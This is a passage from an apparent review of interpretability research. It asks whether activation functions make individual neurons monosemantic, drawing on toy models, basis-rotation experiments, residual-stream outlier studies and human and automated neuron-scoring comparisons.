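Whether neurons are monosemantic depends on more than sparsity. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix and trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features. They scored each neuron by dividing its largest response to any one feature by the sum of its positive responses to all features. A neuron that responds with 1 to one feature and 0.1 to each of ten others scores 0.5. They generally counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

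Networks with the same architecture, data and final loss ranged from mostly polysemantic to mostly monosemantic, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five more had two. Starting training with negative biases also reliably produced monosemantic solutions. A negative bias keeps a neuron off unless its input is strong enough, which filters out weak interference from other features. Even the most monosemantic networks kept roughly 64 highly polysemantic neurons.

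This result is stronger evidence against sufficiency than the experiments with too few neurons, because these networks had twice as many neurons as features. Features did not have to share neurons, and neither the architecture nor the data determined whether they did. The result is also somewhat encouraging, because monosemantic neurons did not reduce accuracy in these networks. When Jermyn and colleagues switched to absolute values, the more monosemantic networks even had lower loss.

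Chance can also put two features on one neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes networks that have enough neurons for every feature, but whose random initial weights tie several features to the same neuron. With m neurons, the probability that two given features start with the same best-matching neuron is 1/m. Since 256 features form 32,640 pairs, even a network with 4,096 neurons would start with about eight pairs that share a neuron. Some of these overlaps survive training because features that rarely occur together seldom interfere. Shi and colleagues add that noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can preserve the overlap.

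The choice of loss also matters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 features, with p = 0.02. Under the usual squared error, the network learned half the features perfectly and did not learn the rest. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, the same architecture learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. All five exponents above 2 that they tried spread the error across the features in this way.

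For example, the exponent can have this effect when a network can either represent one feature perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and about 1.13 in the second, so ignoring a feature is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.63, so sharing is better.

The squared-error result limits how far one can generalise from Elhage and colleagues, whose absolute-value networks already had some highly polysemantic neurons at p = 0.03 under squared error. The results may differ because Elhage and colleagues used an output ReLU, which removes negative interference, and features that varied in importance. Even so, sparse features don't make neurons polysemantic under every task and loss.

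Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested what identifies a feature in the shared code by placing the activation values that one feature produced on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output switched to the second feature. The set of active neurons therefore identifies the feature, though no single neuron does. The sparsest storage networks, with their pairs of neurons, work similarly. In both cases the privileged basis still makes the code easy to describe, but in terms of groups of neurons.

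An earlier version of this experiment shows that shared neurons can be misinterpreted. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported that 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions under squared error. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that the architecture had accidentally added a blend of the other inputs to each target. When they removed the blend, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 functions and ignores the other 50. A network trained with the blend lost its advantage immediately when they continued training it without the blend. The original network did spread features over combinations of neurons, but it was probably fitting the blend.

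### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The features may be at right angles to one another but not lie along the neurons' axes, they may not correspond to directions, or the computation may not use features at all.

Misaligned features, which Bereska and Gavves also describe, bear most directly on the sufficiency claim. Chan gives three possible causes. Training may settle on a good but suboptimal solution, for example if random initial weights tie two features to one neuron. This is more likely with sparse features, because the network is rarely penalised for mixing features that seldom occur together. Correlated features may also share a neuron, as in the examples from Dorrell and colleagues, where the range of the data determined whether variables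 mixed. Chan doubts that correlation explains the clearest cases in language models, where a neuron responds strongly to things that are almost certainly unrelated.

The third cause is that the computation itself may require mixing. A layer of ReLU neurons can approximate the product of two numbers by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Its neurons then respond to x + y or x − y. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both and may call them polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. Chan concedes that one could instead call x + y and x − y the natural features, which would make the same neurons monosemantic. The toy experiments avoid this ambiguity only because the experimenter decides in advance what counts as a feature. Their evidence that a privileged basis is not sufficient therefore depends on that choice, which nobody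 has made for a real network.

Features that don't correspond to directions would also count against sufficiency, but the difficulty isn't specific to neurons. As an example, Chan cites an experiment by Black and colleagues in which scaling up an activation vector changed the predicted class. Chan expects networks to use some representations like this, but thinks linear ones may account for the vast majority of their behaviour.

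A privileged basis would be even less help in a network that computed without features. Mathematicians have constructed networks that store memorised answers in the binary digits of their weights and look them up one digit at a time. The activation functions still privilege the axes, but there are no meaningful features for neurons to align with. These constructions show that a privileged basis doesn't make neurons interpretable in every possible network. They are weak evidence about trained networks, since many of them require weights more precise than computers normally store, and Chan thinks training is unlikely to produce them.

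Nobody knows how often any of this happens in real models. Chan has not demonstrated polysemantic neurons without superposition in a real model, and suspects that superposition causes a substantial share of polysemantic neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

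The cause of a layer's polysemanticity does not affect whether a privileged basis is sufficient, but it affects what a researcher can do about the layer. Rotating the layer can give each feature its own axis if the features are perpendicular and only misaligned with the current axes, but not if the layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

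## Experiments that rotate the basis of real networks

The true features of a real network are unknown, but researchers can rotate a layer and measure what changes. If the layer's original axes are no more meaningful than other directions, the rotated units should be as interpretable as the original ones. If the computation doesn't depend on those axes, the rotation shouldn't reduce accuracy.

### Rotating an image classifier after the ReLU

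In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They used a version trained to recognise places. Each of the layer's 256 units produces a map of how active it is at every position in the image.

To score these units, Bau and colleagues collected images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for more than 1,000 concepts such as colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then scored the unit against each concept by dividing the area where the marked and labelled regions overlapped by the total area the two covered. A unit that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept, and the layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector. The threshold is lenient, since two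 regions of equal size pass it if they overlap by about 8%.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units. Each rotated unit was a weighted sum of all the original ones, with weights typically around 0.06 in size. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. When they applied the same rotation gradually, the number of concepts detected fell further the more they rotated.

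The rotation did not have to reduce accuracy, because it came after the ReLU and the next layer could undo it exactly. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, confirms that the later layers can learn to do this. Retraining the top layers of an AlexNet raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations, and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The same information can therefore be much easier or harder to read from single units, depending on the axes.

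This contradicted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which had found random directions just as meaningful as single units, judging each direction only by the images that activated it most. Those images can mislead. In the extended version of Network Dissection, the top images for one rotated unit consistently showed heads, yet over the whole dataset the unit matched heads less well than the best single neuron did.

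The 80% fall supports the weaker form of the sufficiency claim, that neurons in a privileged basis are on the whole easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. It doesn't establish that most neurons respond to only one feature, because the method gave each detector only its best label, even if other things also activated it. The experiment also compared neurons only with random directions, so a search might still find directions that match concepts better than the neurons do. In any basis, the method also misses directions that track concepts not included in the labels.

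### Removing the ReLU removes the advantage

If the activation function makes AlexNet's axes easier to read, the advantage should disappear in a layer without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier. Its blocks add their outputs to a running sum, much as a transformer's blocks do, but ResNet-50 also applies a ReLU to the sum. They trained a second version without that ReLU, and it still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also examined ConvNeXt, a newer classifier that doesn't apply an activation function to the sum either.

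Rotating the sum reduced the share of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet, but left it unchanged in the version without the ReLU. Both networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, as one would expect if nothing aligned concepts with their axes.

This is the most direct evidence for the weaker form of the necessity claim, that without a privileged basis a unit is no more likely to be interpretable than a random direction. Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which, unlike Adam, privileges no axes. ResNets still normalise each unit separately inside their blocks, which makes the axes slightly special, but evidently not enough to make them easier to interpret.

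In ConvNeXt, the share of interpretable units rose with rotation, so its stored coordinates were harder to interpret than random directions. Godfrey and colleagues saw a similar rise in a convolutional layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50. The rotation argument predicts no difference on average. Unless the rise is a quirk of these particular networks, their stored axes are special in a way that makes them harder to interpret, although researchers usually expect special axes to be easier to interpret.

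### Rotating before the ReLU

Brown and colleagues applied the rotation before the ReLU instead of after it. They started with a small convolutional network that had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They rotated the first layer's pre-activations (the values that go into the ReLU), froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network.

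This time retraining did not undo the increase in error. The error grew with each additional rotated layer, and it was about as large as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing just one layer also raised the error significantly, and the increase was larger for deeper layers.

Freezing layers might cause some of this loss. Godfrey and colleagues had tested this on the same type of network, with a baseline accuracy of about 87%. In some trials they rotated a layer's pre-activations, and in others they shuffled its units and multiplied each by a random positive number, changes that commute with ReLU. They then froze everything up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. Shuffling and rescaling reduced accuracy far less than rotation did, so most of the loss came from the rotation rather than the freezing.

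Brown and colleagues conclude that the directions of individual neurons are significant. These directions do matter to the computation, since ReLU discards different information after a rotation, but it doesn't follow that the neurons are interpretable. The earlier network that computes |x + y| is a counterexample, because rotating its two neurons would ruin the computation even though each responds to both cats and cars.

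The loss of accuracy therefore measures how much a network depends on where its neurons switch on and off. Of the two experiments, only the one by Bau and colleagues is evidence about interpretability. They measured whether single units match concepts, and their rotation changed those matches without changing what the network could compute.

### Different training runs, different neurons

If only certain bases work well, we might expect separately trained networks to settle on the same one. To test this, Brown and colleagues took two networks trained from different random starting weights and paired their neurons to maximize the total correlation between them. The paired neurons were far from identical, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed their correlation. In all but the narrowest networks, the neurons of two untrained networks matched better than those of two trained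 ones.

The networks look more alike by another measure. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the late layers of another through a connection that could only reorder and rescale neurons. At all but one layer, the combined network's accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the originals'. A connection that could apply any linear map brought the accuracy closer, which suggests that some information lies along neurons in both networks and some lies along different directions in each.

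A neuron's label therefore applies to one training run, and a researcher can't assume a retrained copy of the network will contain a matching neuron. However, Brown and colleagues got the later neurons of two networks to match much more closely by copying the first two blocks of one network into the other, freezing them and training the rest afresh.

### Moving the special axes

The rotation tests rotate the activations but keep the axes along which the activation function acts. Bird instead changed those axes and trained small autoencoders from scratch. Their activations clustered around the new axes rather than the standard basis.

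Bird chose two of the special directions, rotated a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees through the plane containing them, and recorded the share of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. This share was low at every angle before training, but after training it rose whenever the cone pointed along a special direction. Bird repeated the measurement in planes taken from the standard basis and from a random basis, and found no such regular pattern in either. These measurements differ only in the position of the special directions, so the experiment is good evidence that activation functions cause activations to line up with particular axes.

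Activations don't always line up with the special directions, however. Many were near some special directions and hardly any were near others. Bird also tried activation functions with one more special direction than the layer had units, spaced as evenly as possible. In small networks, the activations then gathered between the special directions, while in larger networks they clustered around those directions. An activation function can therefore privilege an axis and still drive the network's activations away from it.

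Bird tried to interpret a few hand-picked neurons of a network trained on CIFAR images. One gave strongly negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs and horses, which Bird reads as a response to woodland and to the absence of sky and water. Another separated vehicles from pets. Bird calls these readings subjective, and other neurons showed no such pattern. These examples illustrate that some units along the new axes can be interpreted, but they don't show how many.

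### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Some coordinates of the transformer's residual stream take extreme values, even though the stream has no activation function of its own and the rotation argument therefore gives no reason to expect its coordinates to be unusual. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues studied the stream in a 200-million-parameter language model, counting any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. Over a test batch of about 131,000 tokens, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer produced at least one outlier.

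This count depends on the chosen threshold, so Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis. They calculated it across the 1,280 coordinates of each token's activation vector, then averaged the results over many tokens. The earlier example of two sparse sources instead used the kurtosis of one direction across many inputs.

If the stored axes are arbitrary, each feature lies along a random direction, whose coordinates look like independent draws from a Gaussian. The coordinates of a sum of several such features also look Gaussian, so their kurtosis should be 3. At the opposite extreme, a vector with a single non-zero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of about 1,278.

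In the real model, the kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, it dropped to almost exactly 3. High kurtosis is therefore good evidence that the stored axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because features along the axes could have Gaussian values.

One possible cause of the outliers was LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each block. It subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that doesn't subtract the average and uses a single scale for the whole vector, so normalisation no longer depended on the axes. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

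With this change, the model should compute the same function in any rotated basis. Elhage and colleagues checked this by rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The loss changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. This result confirms the rotation argument in a working language model and makes it unlikely that the model relies on the stored axes to limit rounding errors.

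### Training with a rotated stream

Elhage and colleagues then built rotations into training. One model applied the same fixed random rotation to every block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and applied the reverse rotation whenever a block read from the stream. A second model used a separate random rotation for every read and every write, so no two layers worked in the same basis. Both models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one.

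In the CIFAR-10 network, random rotations before a ReLU were about as harmful as not training the layers at all, but random rotations throughout the transformer's residual stream did no measurable harm. Transformers can therefore learn well without special axes in the stream, so whatever makes those axes special in ordinary models is probably a side effect of training.

In both rotated models, the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. When Elhage and colleagues rotated the activations back into the basis in which the blocks do their computations, heavy tails reappeared in the model with one shared rotation. In the model with independent rotations, only slight tails appeared, mostly in early layers. The outliers thus seem to arise when many layers store their weights in the same basis and reinforce one another. This points to Adam as the cause, since it rescales the updates to each stored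 weight separately.

### How much the optimiser explains

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared optimisers by training language models with 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rescaling, and rotates the resulting update back. This keeps Adam's speed, but the rescaling no longer acts along the axes in which the weights are stored.

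Two other parts of the model mattered. The first was softmax, the function that divides an attention head's weight among the tokens. The weights must sum to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. Kaul and colleagues' alternative, softmax-1, allows the weights to sum to less than 1. The second was the scale in the normalisation step, which can be one number for the whole vector or a separate number for each coordinate. Perplexity, in the last column, measures prediction error, so lower is better.

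| Optimiser | Attention | Normalisation scale | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax-1 | single | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | softmax-1 | single | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | softmax-1 | single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | softmax-1 | single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary softmax | single | 323.0 | 27.3 |
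| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | one per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The first five rows support Elhage and colleagues' suspicion. Adam and RMSProp, which rescale each weight's update separately, produced high kurtosis, whereas SGD and OrthoAdam brought it close to 3. The perplexities are harder to compare, because Kaul and colleagues trained the SGD models eight times as long as the others to help them converge.

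The last two rows show that the optimiser is only part of the explanation. OrthoAdam produced low kurtosis only with both softmax-1 and a single normalisation scale. In a small Llama 2-style model, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam without changing the softmax made practically no difference. Attention reads the residual stream only through weight matrices, so ordinary softmax can't favour particular coordinates by itself. Some other dependence on the stored axes must have remained with OrthoAdam, and ordinary softmax presumably amplified it.

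Kaul and colleagues' most striking result also comes from changing the softmax and the optimiser together. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 for the first token and from 352 to 3.0 for the other tokens. Perplexity hardly changed, from 13.4 to 13.3, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that the model doesn't need special axes in the residual stream.

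Some developers now use optimisers that depend less on the axes. Muon rescales a weight matrix's update along the main directions of the gradient instead of weight by weight, so rotating the gradient rotates the step. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter language model, trained it with a variant of Muon. But developers typically still use Adam for the embeddings, which write directly to the stream, so Muon may not remove the outliers. The choice between Muon and Adam makes little difference in fine-tuning, where most of the model's structure already exists. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four of eight tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and almost no difference on the other two.

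### What the outlier coordinates do

Most research suggests that outlier coordinates do something other than carry important features, which weakens the case for examining them. Their most extreme values, known as massive activations, occur in a few coordinates and on a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every vocabulary item at the start of the text in seven language models. In each model, at least 98% of the items produced massive activations there but rarely did so later in the text, so position matters much more than the word. Punctuation marks and line breaks can also trigger massive activations.

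These values appear in an early layer, persist through the middle of the network, and disappear near the end, when a late layer adds values of the opposite sign. While present, they are so much larger than the rest of the vector that normalisation makes the activations for different tokens almost identical. Sun and colleagues therefore compare them to parameters, which are fixed and carry no information about the input.

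Other outliers occur on nearly every token. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found them in several large models. In one version of Qwen3, for example, coordinate 1423 is large for most tokens, regardless of the text. They propose that such coordinates control the scale of the rest of the vector.

Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length. The vector (0, 3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the first coordinate is 12 instead, the length is 13 and the other two coordinates become 0.23 and 0.31, less than half their previous values. The large coordinate itself contributes little, because models learn very small normalisation scales for these coordinates, such as 0.006 compared with an average of 1. This would also explain why separate scales for each coordinate brought the outliers back in Kaul and colleagues' experiment,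 since a model with a single scale can't suppress one coordinate this way.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models need the outliers by capping large values during training. A cap of 1,000 slightly raised the final loss, and a cap of 100 made training fail. When they gave the model another way to rescale its activations, however, the outliers shrank and the loss improved a little. Sun and colleagues also removed most massive activations without harming the model, by normalising each block's output. The models seem to need the rescaling, and the outlier coordinates are one way to provide it.

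Outliers in the final layer can affect the output more directly. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites work in which outlier coordinates add a constant to the scores of frequent tokens, making common words slightly more likely in any context.

### Whether an unusual coordinate is an interpretable one

These findings show what some single coordinates of the residual stream do. Coordinate 1423 probably scales down the others, and if that counts as an interpretation, it is another counterexample to the literal claim that a privileged basis is necessary. But this describes the coordinate's effect inside the model, not the property of the text that makes it rise or fall, which is what researchers usually want to learn from a neuron. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input.

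Outliers are also a poor guide to whether the architecture privileges the axes. Sun and colleagues replaced normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, which gives the stream's axes a special role, much as an activation function would. Yet the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153. Kurtosis is high when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and an architecture can privilege its axes without producing that pattern.

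We also can't learn much about the ordinary coordinates from kurtosis, because a few extreme values would raise it even if the other coordinates were as arbitrary as the rotation argument implies. In Elhage and colleagues' model, at least 95% of the coordinates in a typical layer never produced an outlier. Testing whether these coordinates are arbitrary would require scoring them against random directions, as Bau and colleagues did for AlexNet. The closest result comes from Godfrey and colleagues' image classifiers, where the coordinates of a running sum without a ReLU scored no better than random directions in one network and worse in the other.

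## How interpretable single neurons are when people and models score them

Rotation experiments compare a layer's own axes with random ones, but they don't measure how many neurons a person could understand. To find that out, researchers have scored individual neurons in language models and image classifiers by testing how well people or language models can predict what activates each neuron.

### How researchers score a neuron

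In one test, an experimenter shows a person several images that strongly activate a neuron, then asks which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing gives the right answer half the time. Anyone who has spotted the pattern will do better, without having to describe it.

Testing every neuron of a language model this way would take too long, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 instead in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read excerpts of text marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what activates the neuron. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

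*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two scoring methods that need less compute. In detection, a language model uses a description of the neuron to predict whether anything in an excerpt activates the neuron. In fuzzing, the model predicts whether one highlighted token activates it.

These automated tests score a neuron and its description together, so a low score may mean that the neuron has no clear meaning or only that the description is poor. To separate these possibilities, Paulo and Belrose used a test without descriptions. They showed an evaluator five excerpts, four of which activated the same unit, and asked for the odd one out. For 56 latents, the hidden units of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), people chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

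### What the strongest activations leave out

A description can fail by leaving out things that activate the neuron or by covering things that don't. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that most human studies detect only the first failure, because they ask whether a description fits the inputs that activate the neuron most. If a neuron responds only to golden retrievers, the description "animals" fits all its top images, even though most animals don't activate it.

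Automated tests usually include random text to catch descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, warns that this is a weak check. Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, but few random excerpts contain that word, so the error barely lowers the score.

Top examples also don't show what a neuron does when it is only slightly active. Some neurons in the toy networks had one strong primary feature and several weak secondary ones, and would have seemed monosemantic in a test that used only top examples. Weak activations are harder to interpret even for SAE latents. In Paulo and Belrose's test, people found the intruder 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the strongest activations. In another version, all five excerpts activated the same latent, four strongly and one weakly. The language model Llama 3.1 70B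 picked out the weak one 51% of the time, so the weak activations often differed noticeably from the strong ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between a description and a neuron's activations over all inputs. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. The estimate is also sensitive to labeling mistakes. The raters they hired were wrong 13% of the time, so if only one of 1,000 images shows a lizard, a rater would report about 130 lizards that aren't there. They cut the cost about 150-fold by choosing which images to label and weighing the raters' answers statistically. They then compared several ways of describing neurons in two vision models. The best method described each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as dog and cat weighted three to two, which is what one would expect if many of these neurons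 are polysemantic.

Even an accurate description of what activates a neuron may not explain what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron active on full stops, which could be preparing the model to capitalise the next word or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions by checking whether neurons responded to all and only the text described, and by intervening on the neurons. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal effect that the descriptions implied.

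### The scores that made neurons look unpromising

Bills and colleagues scored all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those were not very interesting. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score was 0.151. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that scores fell as the model under study grew.

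Each of these neurons has its own activation function, so their low scores are some evidence that a privileged basis is not sufficient. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the method accounts for part of the low scores. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores rose when it revised a description after looking for counterexamples. OpenAI also acknowledged that a short description can't capture complex behaviour, and that a neuron might represent a single concept for which people have no word.

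In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared neurons in a one-layer transformer with features learned by a sparse autoencoder. The transformer had 512 ReLU neurons, and one of them responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder learned 4,096 feature directions from the neurons' activations.

Bricken and colleagues divided each neuron's or feature's activations into 11 intervals, from barely active to most active, and sampled from all of them to avoid relying on top examples. One author scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which. The scores depended on how confident and specific the explanation was, and on whether it fitted both the text that activated the neuron or feature and the tokens that the neuron or feature made more likely. Bricken and colleagues considered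 a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the author couldn't even guess what it represented.

The language model Claude also predicted activations better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and judged whether that feature or neuron would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

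One person scored the neurons and the learned directions, all from one small model, but the gap between the two sets of scores is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain. The neurons and the directions belong to the same ReLU layer, so the result is good evidence against the claim that a privileged basis is sufficient for interpretable neurons. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that neurons are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions, because the autoencoder's directions were found by a search.

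### What better descriptions changed

Choi and colleagues showed how much a neuron's score can depend on the description. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2 XL. Because the Llama neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, they described the two cases separately. For each case, they generated 25 descriptions and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations.

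Trying several descriptions of a neuron matters because most can be wrong. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidate descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Any of the other four, which mentioned technical terms, capital letters or stability, would have made the neuron look uninterpretable.

On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average. A human expert's descriptions averaged 0.55, although the expert spent about three and a half minutes on each neuron and could revise a description after seeing its score. Choi and colleagues had trained the scoring model on similar automated descriptions, so it may have favoured the automated ones. With an ordinary language model as the scorer, the automated descriptions averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34.

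Even 0.38 is much higher than the earlier average of 0.151, but the two studies used different models and text, so better descriptions may account for only part of the improvement. Choi and colleagues also scored each description on the 20 excerpts that activated the neuron most and only five random ones. Their scores therefore provide little evidence about weak activations, where Bricken and colleagues had found neurons most confusing. For instance, some "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible. The results weaken the case that neurons in large models are mostly meaningless, but they don't establish that a typical neuron has only one meaning.

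### People compare neurons with learned directions

The largest human comparison used images. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed the checks. Each person judged either neurons or learned directions in 40 trials.

Colin and colleagues tested 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers that use ReLU, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, nine images on the right of the screen strongly activated a neuron or direction, and nine on the left were contrasting images. The person chose which of two further images belonged with those on the right.

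They used non-negative matrix factorisation, a form of dictionary learning that allows no negative numbers, to find a matching direction for each neuron. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, split the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If the neuron responded to a mixture of things, this direction should isolate one of them.

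In the first experiment, with ResNet50, people chose correctly in 78.8% of trials for neurons and 83.5% for learned directions. But people could answer some trials from the object's category alone. A neuron that responds to scales will have fish on the right and perhaps dogs on the left, so a person can choose the picture of a fish without noticing the scales. The second experiment reduced this problem by choosing contrasting images from the same or related categories. The gap widened, with people choosing correctly in 76.2% of trials for neurons and 85.1% for directions. The third experiment used the same control with VGG16, and the results were 77.1% for neurons and 81.5% for directions. Learned directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable trend.

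If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, 76.2% correct means that they recognised it in about 52% of trials, compared with about 70% for the learned directions. So people could often interpret the neurons. This doesn't contradict the median score of 0 from Bricken and colleagues, who studied a language model and sampled weak activations too, whereas Colin and colleagues took the example images for each neuron from the 150 that activated it most.

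The study also found that comparing networks only by their neurons can be misleading. People did about equally well with the neurons of ResNet50 and VGG16, but better with ResNet50's learned directions than with VGG16's. ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons, averaging 0.40 to VGG16's 0.45 on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over the whole layer) to 1 (concentrated on one neuron). Both networks have a privileged basis, but ResNet50's features align with it less closely.

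### Why some neurons in a layer are clearer than others

Neurons in the same layer can also differ widely in how interpretable they are. In several layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues found that the scores formed two peaks, with one group of neurons much easier to describe than the other. Colin and colleagues cite Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), who found that most image models have many interpretable units and differ mainly in how many very uninterpretable ones they have. Since all the neurons in a layer have the same activation function, a privileged basis can't explain the differences within that layer.

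Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) propose in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* that a neuron is more interpretable if it is often active while others are silent. In a layer with two ReLU neurons, for example, ReLU turns (5, −2) into (5, 0), which lies on the first neuron's axis, so that neuron alone represents whatever the layer retains about the input. But ReLU leaves (3, 4) unchanged, and the two neurons represent that input together. A neuron's axis therefore matters most on inputs where other neurons are off.

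Klindt and colleagues tested this on an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. For each neuron, they measured how closely its activity followed the average activity of the other neurons. They then used a neural network trained to compare images to measure how similar the neuron's five most activating images looked. Neurons that followed the average more closely had less similar images, as predicted.

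This evidence is suggestive but limited, because it's a correlation within one layer and depends on five top images per neuron. The similarity measure predicted people's judgements only moderately well, at best 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some directions also scored higher than others before the network was trained. Clusters of activations already had more similar images than single neurons did, so part of the score reflects the images themselves rather than anything the network learned.

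The same measure gives some support to the weaker claim about neurons and arbitrary directions. Klindt and colleagues summed the activity of every pair of neurons in the layer, which gives a direction halfway between the two neurons' axes. Most of these sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, and the clearest neurons gained least from being combined. However, that is a demanding standard, and a good fraction of the sums still exceeded it.

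### Networks trained to be sparse

If neurons are easier to interpret when few others are active, one could train a network to activate only a few at a time. Bricken and colleagues tried this before turning to autoencoders. In the most extreme case, they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

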